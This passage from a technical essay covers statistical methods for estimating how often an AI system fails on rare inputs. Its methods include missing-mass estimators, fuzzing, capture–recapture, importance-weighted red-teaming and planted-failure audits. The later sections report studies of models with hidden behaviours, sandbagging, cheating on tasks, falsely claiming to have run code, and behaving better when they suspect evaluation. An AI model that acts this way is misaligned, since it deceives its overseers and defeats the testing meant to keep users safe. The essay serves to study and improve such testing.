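| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0059 | 89% |

With 25 or 50 encounters, the "upper bound" was too low almost half the time. The 89% in the last row mostly reflects the fact that about 89% of those samples had found all 20 bugs, which left nothing to underestimate. Each missed bug accounted for 5% of encounters, and the estimate could reach 5% only if at least five bugs had been seen exactly once. The average was 0.6, so the estimate was too low in nearly every sample that had missed a bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe the estimate as noisy and suggest that testers also put a bound on the sampling error.

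The counts must also reflect how many users encountered each defect. Most defects in public bug databases have a single report no matter how many people encountered them, so almost every defect would look like a singleton.

Repairing a bug can also make the estimate too low, by exposing bugs that users couldn't reach before. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a bug hidden behind another adds no extra risk, because only users who reach the first can reach the second, but this holds only for the version under test. Suppose a well-known bug stops 10% of users from going any further. It adds nothing to the estimate for unseen bugs, since it appears many times in the sample. Once the developer repairs it, all of those users could run into a second bug that nobody had been able to reach, so the developer needs a fresh sample from the repaired version.

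### How precise the estimate can be

A real upper bound has to allow for chance. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ)/n),

whatever the probabilities of the different kinds. Their lower bound subtracts the same allowance and a further 1/n. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the allowance is 2.41 × √(4.38/10,000), or about 0.05. Even if no kind appeared exactly once, the tester could say only that the missing mass was below 5%. It would take about 26 trillion observations to reduce the allowance to one in a million.

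A tester can get a tighter bound by splitting the sample in two. The first 5,000 observations give a list of known kinds, and the other 5,000 show how often a kind outside that list appears. If none does, the 3/n rule puts the missing mass below 0.0006 at 95% confidence, about 84 times lower than the bound from the general formula. This is still far too high to rule out a catastrophe that happens once in a million uses. As with bounds on the failure probability, no method can go below about 3/n without further assumptions.

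Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage for every possible distribution, however large the sample. Their proof uses pairs of distributions in which each kind is about half as probable as the one before. Both distributions in a pair can produce the same sample while their missing masses differ by a ratio of 7 to 5, so any estimate from that sample must be wrong for at least one of them. The error they guarantee is tiny, so the result matters mainly in principle. The Good–Turing estimate becomes accurate in percentage terms if there is a long tail of rare kinds, because a large sample then always contains many singletons. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's failures have such a tail.

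According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), the missing mass, which is the total probability of all unseen kinds, doesn't distinguish many extremely rare kinds from one moderately common kind. For example, a missing mass of one in 10,000 might consist of a thousand failure modes too rare to be worth repairing one by one, or of a single failure mode that one repair would remove.

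### Counting an attacker's finds

If the observations come from an attacker, f₁/n estimates the probability that the attacker's next attempt will find a failure mode not yet seen. This probability depends on the proposal distribution q and not on the deployment distribution p.

The invented chatbot fails on every question about invisibility and every request for a phone number. The attacker asks about invisibility half the time and requests a phone number once in a billion attempts. After 10,000 attempts it has found about 5,000 failures, all about invisibility. No kind of failure appears exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is zero. This is almost exactly right for the attacker, whose true chance is one in a billion. But users request a phone number once in 1,000 questions, so they are a million times more likely per question to encounter the failure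 the attacker missed.

If training makes an attacker abandon the approaches it rarely uses, the singletons (failure modes found only once) disappear and the estimated probability of unseen failure modes falls. The chatbot then looks safer, although it hasn't changed.

Bubeck and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests of power grids. Engineers had built samplers to pick out the dangerous faults from a list that could exceed 100,000. Each sampler usually found only a few of them, and sometimes arbitrary design choices determined which ones. Bubeck and colleagues propose building several samplers and estimating the missing mass of each. At each step, their algorithm adds a bonus to the estimates for samplers it has seldom used, then draws from the sampler with the highest total. They prove that this works nearly as well as knowing the true missing masses, provided that no two samplers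 can find the same dangerous fault.

A red team could divide its budget among several attackers in the same way. The estimates would show which attackers were running out of new failures to find. They would not include failures that none of the attackers could find.

### Software testing as species discovery

The fullest use of these methods in testing is in *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies techniques that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest, treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species.

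In Böhme's main example, a kind is the path that an input takes through the program's code, combined with whether the program crashes. This gives the tester something to count even if every test passes. Any crash would be a new kind, so if none has occurred yet, the chance of a new kind is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library for a week, with these results from the first day:

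| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance of a new path on the next input | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated total number of paths | about 6,370 | about 5,200 |

The last row comes from a formula called Chao1, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of kinds found, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. A *discovery curve* plots the number of kinds found against the number of tests. By 24 hours the curve was nearly flat, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop there. Chao1 implied that about 107 paths remained, but AFL had found about 300 more by the end of the week, for a total of 5,392.

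A discovery curve can also flatten and then rise again. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method forecast 71.7% for five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within one percentage point. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. AFL makes altered copies of inputs that reached new code, so one discovery can quickly lead to many others.

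The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every observation comes from the same distribution, which isn't true of an adaptive search. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk that remains in an adaptive test. A tester who stopped when the estimate fell to the permitted level might have needed to run the test orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that far. Some researchers have suggested that this bias becomes negligible once the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to check this on artificial programs in which all the code is reachable.

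The same problem arises when the attacker is still learning, because its early and late attempts come from different distributions. The tester can freeze the attacker and count only the failures it finds afterwards. The estimate is then valid for the frozen attacker, which may try only a very narrow range of attacks.

Searches that move in small steps also bias the estimate. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the Good–Turing estimate can remain wrong no matter how large the sample is, if each observation tends to repeat the one before. Suppose an attacker tries ten variations of every successful idea before moving to the next, and finds 100 kinds of failure in 1,000 successful attacks. Every kind appears ten times, so the estimated probability of finding a new kind is zero, even though every change of idea has led to one.

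The opposite error occurs when a single test can reveal many kinds at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a long stretch of new code. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n rises to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was about a fifth of that of the ordinary estimate. A tester who gives one long conversation several failure labels should likewise count conversations instead of labels.

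Estimates from a fuzzer or an attacker are still useful. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) interprets such an estimate as the chance that someone with a similar tool, and no greater resources, will find a vulnerability that the tester missed. This interpretation suits hostile users better than ordinary ones, because hostile users search for failures. The estimate covers only failures that the test can recognise, so an attacker whose classifier looks for offensive language could elicit any number of sycophantic replies without recording a failure.

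### Reweighting the estimate

Importance weights can convert an attacker's finds into an estimate for ordinary use, at least in principle. Let p_c be the probability of failure kind c in ordinary use and q_c its probability under a fixed proposal distribution. The tester adds up p_c/q_c for the kinds seen exactly once and divides by n:

M̂ = (1/n) Σ p_c/q_c, summed over the kinds seen exactly once.

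The average value of M̂ follows in three steps:

1. In n independent tests, kind c appears exactly once with probability n q_c (1 − q_c)ⁿ⁻¹.
2. When it does, it adds p_c/(n q_c) to the estimate.
3. Multiplying these gives p_c (1 − q_c)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average of M̂ is Σ p_c (1 − q_c)ⁿ⁻¹, provided that every q_c is above zero.

Each term is the probability of a kind in ordinary use, multiplied by the chance that n − 1 tests would miss it. The estimate is therefore correct on average, and if q equals p it becomes the Good–Turing estimate. The tester doesn't need to know p_c and q_c for a whole kind and can instead use the importance weight of the one input that revealed it, because the weights of the inputs in kind c average p_c/q_c.

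Unfortunately, the right average is no more useful here than it was for the failure probability itself. Consider a kind of failure that users meet once in 1,000 uses, and a search of 10,000 tests:

| Chance that one test draws this kind (q_c) | Chance that the search misses it | Chance that it appears exactly once | Amount it then adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 37% | 0.001 |
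| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9% | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 0.001% | 100 |

In the first row, the estimate gives a reasonable idea of the risk. In the last row, it omits this kind of failure in nearly every search, and an extremely rare search gives an impossible estimate of 100. In the earlier example with two failure regions, the missed region also adds nothing to the estimate in almost every run.

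A 10% defensive component would guarantee at least the chance in the first row, but again only because of its 1,000 ordinary inputs.

Knowing the probabilities of the kinds found does allow a less noisy estimate. Braams (2026), in *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, studies problems, common in physics, in which drawing a point reveals its relative probability. Braams uses these probabilities to average out the luck of whether a point appeared once or several times. For a search with known p_c and q_c, a similar approach would add up

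p_c (1 − q_c)ⁿ / [1 − (1 − q_c)ⁿ]

over all the kinds found, including those seen many times. This also has the right average, and a kind that the search never finds still contributes nothing.

### Comparing two teams

If two teams test the same system separately, the overlap between the failure modes they find gives an estimate of how many exist in total. The method is called capture–recapture, after the way ecologists estimate an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use it to estimate the total number of defects from those found by independent inspectors.

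Suppose that one team finds 30 failure modes, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30 modes, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the modes, there must be 20/0.4 = 50 in total. The general formula is

N̂ = (number found by team 1) × (number found by team 2) / (number found by both),

which gives 30 × 20/12 = 50. The teams have found 38 different modes between them, so about 12 remain.

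Chance alone makes this a rough figure. If there were 50 modes, all equally easy to find, the overlap would fall between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time, giving estimates between 40 and 67.

Shared blind spots are a worse problem, because more testing by the same teams doesn't remove them. Suppose the system has 100 failure modes, and neither team would think to test for 50 of them. The teams search the other 50 independently and again find 30 and 20, with 12 in common. The estimate is still 50, because the modes that neither team would test for don't affect it.

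The same thing happens to a lesser degree when the modes that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other. The overlap is then larger than independent searches would produce, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low. With 100 modes, independent teams that found 30 and 20 of them would share 6 on average. If the teams deliberately divided the work, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high. An overlap of 3, for example, would give an estimate of 200 even if there were only 100 modes.

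Two attackers built from the same language model and scored by the same classifier are likely to miss many of the same failures. Comparing the findings of a trained attacker, a human red team and a sample of user complaints would be more informative, since they find failures in different ways. Even if their findings agreed closely, there could still be failures that all three tend to miss.

The result is also a count of modes, not a probability. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas observe that ten defects in an obscure settings menu put fewer users at risk than one on the sign-in screen. Twelve unseen modes could add almost nothing to the failure probability or account for most of it.

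### Choosing what counts as a kind

All of these methods depend on how the tester sorts failures into kinds, so the same failures from the same chatbot can produce very different estimates. The developer with 100 failures had counts of 48, 30, 12, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which gave an estimate of 3%. If the developer put the last three into one category called "other", no kind would appear exactly once and the estimate would be zero. If the chatbot gave out a different phone number in each of the 48 failures in the largest group, and the developer treated every number as a separate kind, 51 kinds would appear exactly once and the estimate would be 51%.

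Capture–recapture is just as sensitive to how finely failures are sorted. If the two teams sorted their finds into eight broad categories and each team had something in all eight, the formula would give a total of eight, leaving none to find. If they counted every prompt as its own kind, they would probably have none in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, used data from wearable motion sensors to measure how much of a system's real use falls into situations with too few examples in the data. This share rose as they divided 14 activities into 44 situations by sensor tilt, and then into 78 by intensity of movement. In a still finer version, about 95% of use fell into situations with fewer than five examples. They take this as a sign that the data cover real use poorly. That may be true, but a fine enough division would give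 a figure close to 100% for any data set.

As with failure modes, the best division depends on whether the tester wants to repair failures or estimate their probability. The tester should choose the rule for dividing before looking at the counts. Reporting results under a coarser and a finer division would also show readers how much the estimate depends on the choice.

### A limit on every search

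In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme answers an old objection to drawing conclusions about untested inputs. The computer scientist John Rushby argued that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Software can work on one input and fail on a very similar one, so tests give little reason to expect that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Böhme replies that statistical estimates don't need smooth behaviour, and that typical programs don't resemble the awkward cases critics construct. The first reply is sound for a random sample of ordinary use, but it isn't enough for a search that aims to find rare failures with far fewer tests.

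The possible inputs can be divided into cells that each have probability ε in ordinary use. If ε is one in a million, there are a million cells. Suppose the system fails on every input in one cell and works on all other inputs, its behavior in the other cells gives no clue to which cell is bad, and every cell is equally likely to be the bad one. The tester can choose each test based on all earlier results but can't look inside the system.

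1. Imagine running the search on a perfect system that never fails. Its n tests touch at most n cells.
2. On the real system, every test passes until the search enters the bad cell. Up to that point the results are the same as on the perfect system, so the search makes the same choices.
3. The search therefore finds the failure only if the bad cell is one of those n or fewer cells.
4. The bad cell is equally likely to be anywhere, so the chance of finding it is at most nε.

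Without any information about where a failure is, 10,000 tests have at most a 1% chance of finding one that occurs once in a million uses. A 95% chance takes at least 950,000 tests, or about three million if the tests are sampled at random. Even the best search is therefore only about three times as fast as random testing, and it gains that much only by never testing the same cell twice.

The argument applies to estimates as well as searches. Suppose all n tests pass and the tester reports an upper bound below ε. That report is correct for the perfect system, but if there is a bad cell, the tester would still make the same report with probability at least 1 − nε, and it would be wrong. So a bound that holds 95% of the time for every such system cannot be lower than about 0.95/n.

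Finding other failures first hardly changes this. The argument can start from a system that has only the known failure modes instead of a perfect one. If an additional bad cell is equally likely to be anywhere else, the known modes give no clue to its position, and the chance of finding it is still at most about nε.

Adversarial search works because real failures are not scattered at random. But any search that does much better than nε relies on an assumption about where failures lie. Uesato and colleagues assumed that a finished agent fails on the same sorts of input as its earlier versions. Deep-PrAE assumes that anything more extreme than a failing input also fails. A trained attacker depends on new successful attacks resembling old ones. A solver that analyses a whole neural network avoids the limit by using the network's internal structure instead of running tests.

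The further a search beats the limit, the more its assumption contributed. The simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so 33 tests chosen without information about where it falls would have found a fall about 0.03% of the time. The learned adversary typically needed only 33 tests to find one, so the training log must have contained information about where some of the falls were.

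## Testing the search on failures whose probability is known

A tester can check a search's assumption about where failures lie by running the search on a problem whose answer is already known. The search's own results can't confirm that assumption. The known answer can come from a very large random sample, like the ones Uesato and colleagues used for their simulated agents. The tester can also plant failures in a system, or hide a known failure mode from the attacker and see whether the search finds it.

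### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) built a check of this kind in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The "failure" is a harmless event in which the model outputs one particular next token. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, including hexadecimal digits, scraps of Python code and jumbled English words. Each input token is drawn independently, so p(x) is known exactly.

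To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and counted how often it produced each token. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs per token. In that many plain random samples, the most common of these tokens would appear 0.66 times on average, and the rarest 0.00007 times.

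Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then reweight the results. The first adjusts the probability of each input token separately, favouring tokens that raise the target's score. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, and samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the score that the model gives the target and T controls how strongly the walk favours high scores. This has the same form as the best distribution for a penalised attacker, with the deployment distribution in place of the starting model. Wu and Hilton adapted the walk from a method for finding jailbreaks. They point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if the tester can calculate its importance weights.

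A third method makes its estimate without searching for inputs. It runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the *activations*, the internal numbers from which the model calculates its final scores. It then splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns n real examples into n² artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

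Wu and Hilton illustrate the appeal of such methods with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code from which nobody can work out the input. No search could therefore find an input that gives a chosen code, but the probability of each code is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. In their experiments, however, both input searches beat the recombination method.

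### When the search returns zero

The input searches often returned an estimate of exactly zero. An importance sampler returns zero only if none of its inputs produced the target output, because each one that did would have added a positive amount to the estimate. A zero therefore means that the search never reached the failure set, and is no evidence that the output can't occur. This coverage failure is at least visible, unlike the one in the earlier example with two failure regions, where the sampler reached only one region and gave an estimate that looked normal.

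Wu and Hilton's scoring formula can't score an estimate of zero, so they replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing the constants a, b and c to fit the true probabilities of the other tokens. Adding b turned zeros into small positive numbers. A tester who doesn't know any true probabilities can't make this correction.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with different scoring and fixed an error in the published code for the recombination method. This time the input searches came last. Both changes could have contributed to the reversal.

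Parulekar and Liu added a method of their own, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of text:

1. Record the activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs and rescale them so that they vary by similar amounts in every direction.
2. Fit a simple probability distribution to them. It treats the directions as independent and has heavier tails than a bell curve.
3. Start with 2,000 sets of activations, and score each by how far the target token is ahead of or behind its strongest rival.
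4. In each round, keep the best 40% and move their copies in 900 small random steps.
5. When the target token wins, multiply together the shares that survived each round.

If each round reduces the probability to 40% of its previous value, it takes about 23 rounds to reach one in a billion. Activations can change by tiny amounts, so the search can approach the target gradually. Text doesn't allow this, because changing a single token may completely change the model's output.

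The method avoids many of the zeros, but it estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution, which may not match the activations that real inputs produce. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of distribution matters on 12 rare tokens following hexadecimal text. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. That number fell to one with the heavier-tailed distribution they normally used, and to zero with even heavier tails. The choice made little difference for the two other kinds of text they tested.

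The usual checks did not reveal these errors. Parulekar and Liu ran the splitting method five times on each of 264 targets. The five estimates for a target typically agreed to within about 25%, but many were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the error. The statistics used to check whether the random steps are exploring properly also looked normal, even in runs whose estimates were far too low.

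### How heavily to penalise an underestimate

Which method does best depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Parulekar and Liu score an estimate P̂ of a true probability P with the loss

L = P^(α−2) ∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from P to P̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The first factor makes an error of a given ratio cost about the same whether the event is common or rare. The number α sets the balance between the two directions. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low costs as much as one ten times too high. At α = 2, if ε is negligible, the loss becomes

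P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1,

which is the formula that Wu and Hilton used. An estimate ten times too low then costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the costs are 992 and 5.9.

Suppose one method always gives an estimate ten times too high, while a second is exactly right for 24 targets out of 25 and 1,000 times too low for the remaining one. At α = 1.5, their average losses are 3.0 and 2.4, so the second method looks slightly better. At α = 2, the losses are 1.4 and 40, and the first method is far better.

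The experiments showed the same kind of reversal. The table gives average losses over the eight kinds of text, and lower is better.

| Model | Separate-token search | Random-walk search | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer, α = 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
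| 2 layers, α = 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers, α = 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Recombination does best at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It takes about a second per token, while splitting takes 300 to 400 times as long.

The averages don't show how concentrated the errors were. On the two-layer model, hexadecimal text accounts for about 93% of the splitting method's loss at α = 2. At α = 1.5, leaving out hexadecimal text lowers the method's average loss from 51 to 19 over the other seven kinds of text. Because a method can work well on most kinds of input and fail badly on one, a tester should look at the results for each kind separately.

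The losses for the input searches depend heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero, but the comparison between splitting and recombination changed little when Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. Error in the measured "true" probabilities is a bigger concern. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer beat recombination consistently at α = 1.5.

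A harsher penalty for underestimates is reasonable when a missed failure could be catastrophic. But it only changes which method the tester prefers and doesn't help the search find more failures. A method can also score well simply by overestimating every probability.

### Carrying the check over to large models

These results come from tiny models, inputs made of unrelated tokens, and failures of a single token. A chatbot's failures involve ordinary language and may span a long reply or a series of actions. Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether their method's errors follow the same pattern in modern models, so people testing a chatbot shouldn't rely on this ranking of methods. The warning against trusting an estimate because it is repeatable still applies, since one clear counterexample is enough to establish it.

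Running a large model billions of times to measure a rare failure would cost too much, but a tester can do the same comparison with a more common failure. If a failure occurs about once in 1,000 uses, 100,000 plain tests will produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate its probability to within about 10%. The tester can then run the adversarial search with far fewer model runs and check whether its estimate agrees.

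A method that estimates the probability of common failures accurately can still be wrong about rare ones. Parulekar and Liu chose their method's settings using tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which plain sampling can measure. With those settings, the method still severely underestimated the probabilities of some rarer tokens. A tester should therefore check failures at several levels of rarity to see whether the error grows as failures become rarer.

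### Planting failures

A tester can also train a model to misbehave in a particular way and check whether the search finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining the behaviours and methods produced 56 models.

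An automated investigator, itself a language model, questioned each target model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best of the extra tools, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

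Different searches found different behaviours, which an overall success rate doesn't show. When the investigator could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, a separate auditing program, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%. But it identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without the summaries, and a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limits to its standard starting instructions, which mostly concern high-stakes sabotage.

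Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, planted failures that are harder to find. Each of their five models misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies. One failed to warn users of obvious dangers, and another left tasks unfinished. The researchers paired each model with a control without the planted behaviour, then tried ten standard attacks on all ten models and collected 100 replies per attack from each. The behaviour appeared about equally often in both models in each pair. Without the controls, a tester might have counted some of those replies as discoveries.

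Researchers should also check that the planted failure occurs, because training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. If the failure never occurs even under the right conditions, missing it isn't a flaw in the search. When Kane and colleagues used models from AuditBench, they first selected seven that clearly displayed their behaviours. The people running the search should also not know what failure was planted.

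Blind tests are hard to repeat, though. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team of investigators looked for models that were deliberately underperforming. There were ten planted models, and the team couldn't repeat the exercise once it knew the answers, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't estimate a detection rate.

### What a recovery rate means

Suppose a tester plants 20 failures and the search recovers 17. The observed rate is 85%, but a search with a lower true rate could have been lucky. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the rate r at which the chance of recovering 17 or more is just 5%:

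Σ C(20, k) rᵏ (1 − r)²⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 17 to 20.

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k failures from 20. The solution is about 0.66, so the result is consistent with a search that misses a third of such failures. More plants would narrow the range:

| Failures recovered | Lower bound on the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.66 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 |
| 85 of 100 | 0.78 |
| 59 of 59 | 0.95 |

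The calculation assumes that the planted failures are independent, random examples of the failures the tester cares about, so repeated runs don't count as extra examples. AuditBench has 56 models and 16 runs for each, but only 14 behaviours, so it provides much less evidence about a new behaviour than 896 independent examples would.

The bound also does not apply to failures unlike those planted. With AuditBench's best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. Since the overall rate was 58.0%, its success rate on models trained with example conversations must have been about 31%. Both groups of models were trained to have the same 14 behaviours, so a tester who used only the document-trained models would have greatly overestimated how well the search worked on the others. Failures that arise by accident in ordinary training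 might be easier or harder to find than either type.

A recovery rate also doesn't show whether the estimated failure probability is accurate. To test that, the tester can plant a failure whose trigger has a known frequency in real use. Suppose the invented chatbot is changed so that it always fails on a topic that makes up one in 10,000 questions, and it never failed on that topic before. Its failure probability rises by exactly one in 10,000, and the tester can check whether the estimate rises by the same amount. Planting failures with frequencies from one in 1,000 to one in ten million would show roughly how rare a failure can be before the search stops working.

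### Hiding a known failure mode from the attacker

Planted failures are artificial, but most developers also have a list of real ones. They can use it to test whether the attacker is able to find a kind of failure that nobody has shown it:

1. Choose a known failure mode whose frequency in ordinary use is roughly known.
2. Remove every trace of it from the attacker's training examples, starting prompts, failure logs and list of categories.
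3. Retrain the attacker from the beginning and run it with the usual budget against a version of the system that still has the failure.
4. Record whether the attacker finds the failure mode, and how much the estimated failure probability changes.
5. Repeat with each of the other known modes.

If the tester withholds phone-number requests from the attacker testing the invented chatbot, and the attacker doesn't rediscover them, the tester has direct evidence that this search can miss most of the failure probability without warning.

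Some of the experiments come close to this test. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on six of the 14 behaviours and then used them on all 14, but their overall success rates include the six. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four kinds of text before trying the other four, and got similar results on both halves. Xu, Wang and colleagues also tested their predictor of parking failures on target spaces absent from its training data. None of these teams retrained an attacker with one failure mode removed, so their results don't give a rediscovery rate for whole failure modes.

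Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. An attacker built on a language model may have been trained on descriptions of the withheld failure. Questions about invisibility have been a published example since 2022, so a modern attacker that tries them may be repeating its training data. Recent, unpublished failures make a better test, but even these are probably easier to find than the ones still unknown, because somebody has already found them. There are also usually few of them. If an attacker rediscovers all eight withheld modes, the 95% lower bound on its rediscovery rate is only 0.69.

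### Failures that a test cannot produce

All of these checks assume that the system behaves the same in a test as in use, but a language model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The input x includes everything the model can see, so a model that fails only when it doesn't suspect a test fails only on inputs that look real to it. If every test input makes the model suspect a test, q(x) is zero for all of those failures, which breaks the condition for an unbiased estimate. Importance weights can't fix this because they only reweight failures observed in the test, and the test observed none.

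The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) on 2 December. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often considering the possibility changed its behavior.

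Suppose, though, that a model fails once in 1,000 uses when it detects no sign of testing and never fails otherwise, and that it detects such signs in 96% of tests. Of 10,000 tests, only 400 could reveal the failure, and there is a 67% chance that all 400 pass. If they do, the 3/n rule applied to all 10,000 tests would appear to put the failure probability below 0.0003. Applying it to only the 400 useful tests gives a bound of 0.0075, which is 25 times higher.

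To make that correction, the tester would have to know which 400 tests they were, and a model's output doesn't always show when it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy institute, cites the UK institute's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions.

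There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that reducing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that increasing it had the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, posted online, in which models were given a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, an obvious test could understate some failure rates about fivefold, and the gap may have grown from one model to the next.

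Anthropic has looked for the effect inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test was linked to a substantive choice in 43% of audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. We would need to know that to estimate a failure probability.

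To look for models that behave well only in training, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, and estimating how often the model fails catastrophically on it. This would make q(x) positive everywhere. But a tiny positive probability rarely helps, as the example with two failure regions showed. The search would also still have to find inputs that the model treats as real.

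Kane and colleagues try to avoid having to find such inputs by training a small, randomly chosen part of the model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measuring how quickly the model learns it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, all five of their planted models learned their own hidden behaviour more readily than the controls did, although the examples didn't include the trigger. The method also worked on a failure nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run, and training 5% of its adjustable parameters on this behaviour produced 64% of the level that full training did. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large search had not found in this model, the figure was zero.

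The tester still has to guess which behaviour to look for, and the result can suggest that a tendency exists but doesn't give a probability of failure. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. But the method can respond to a failure that the model never shows during a test, which no importance sampler can do.
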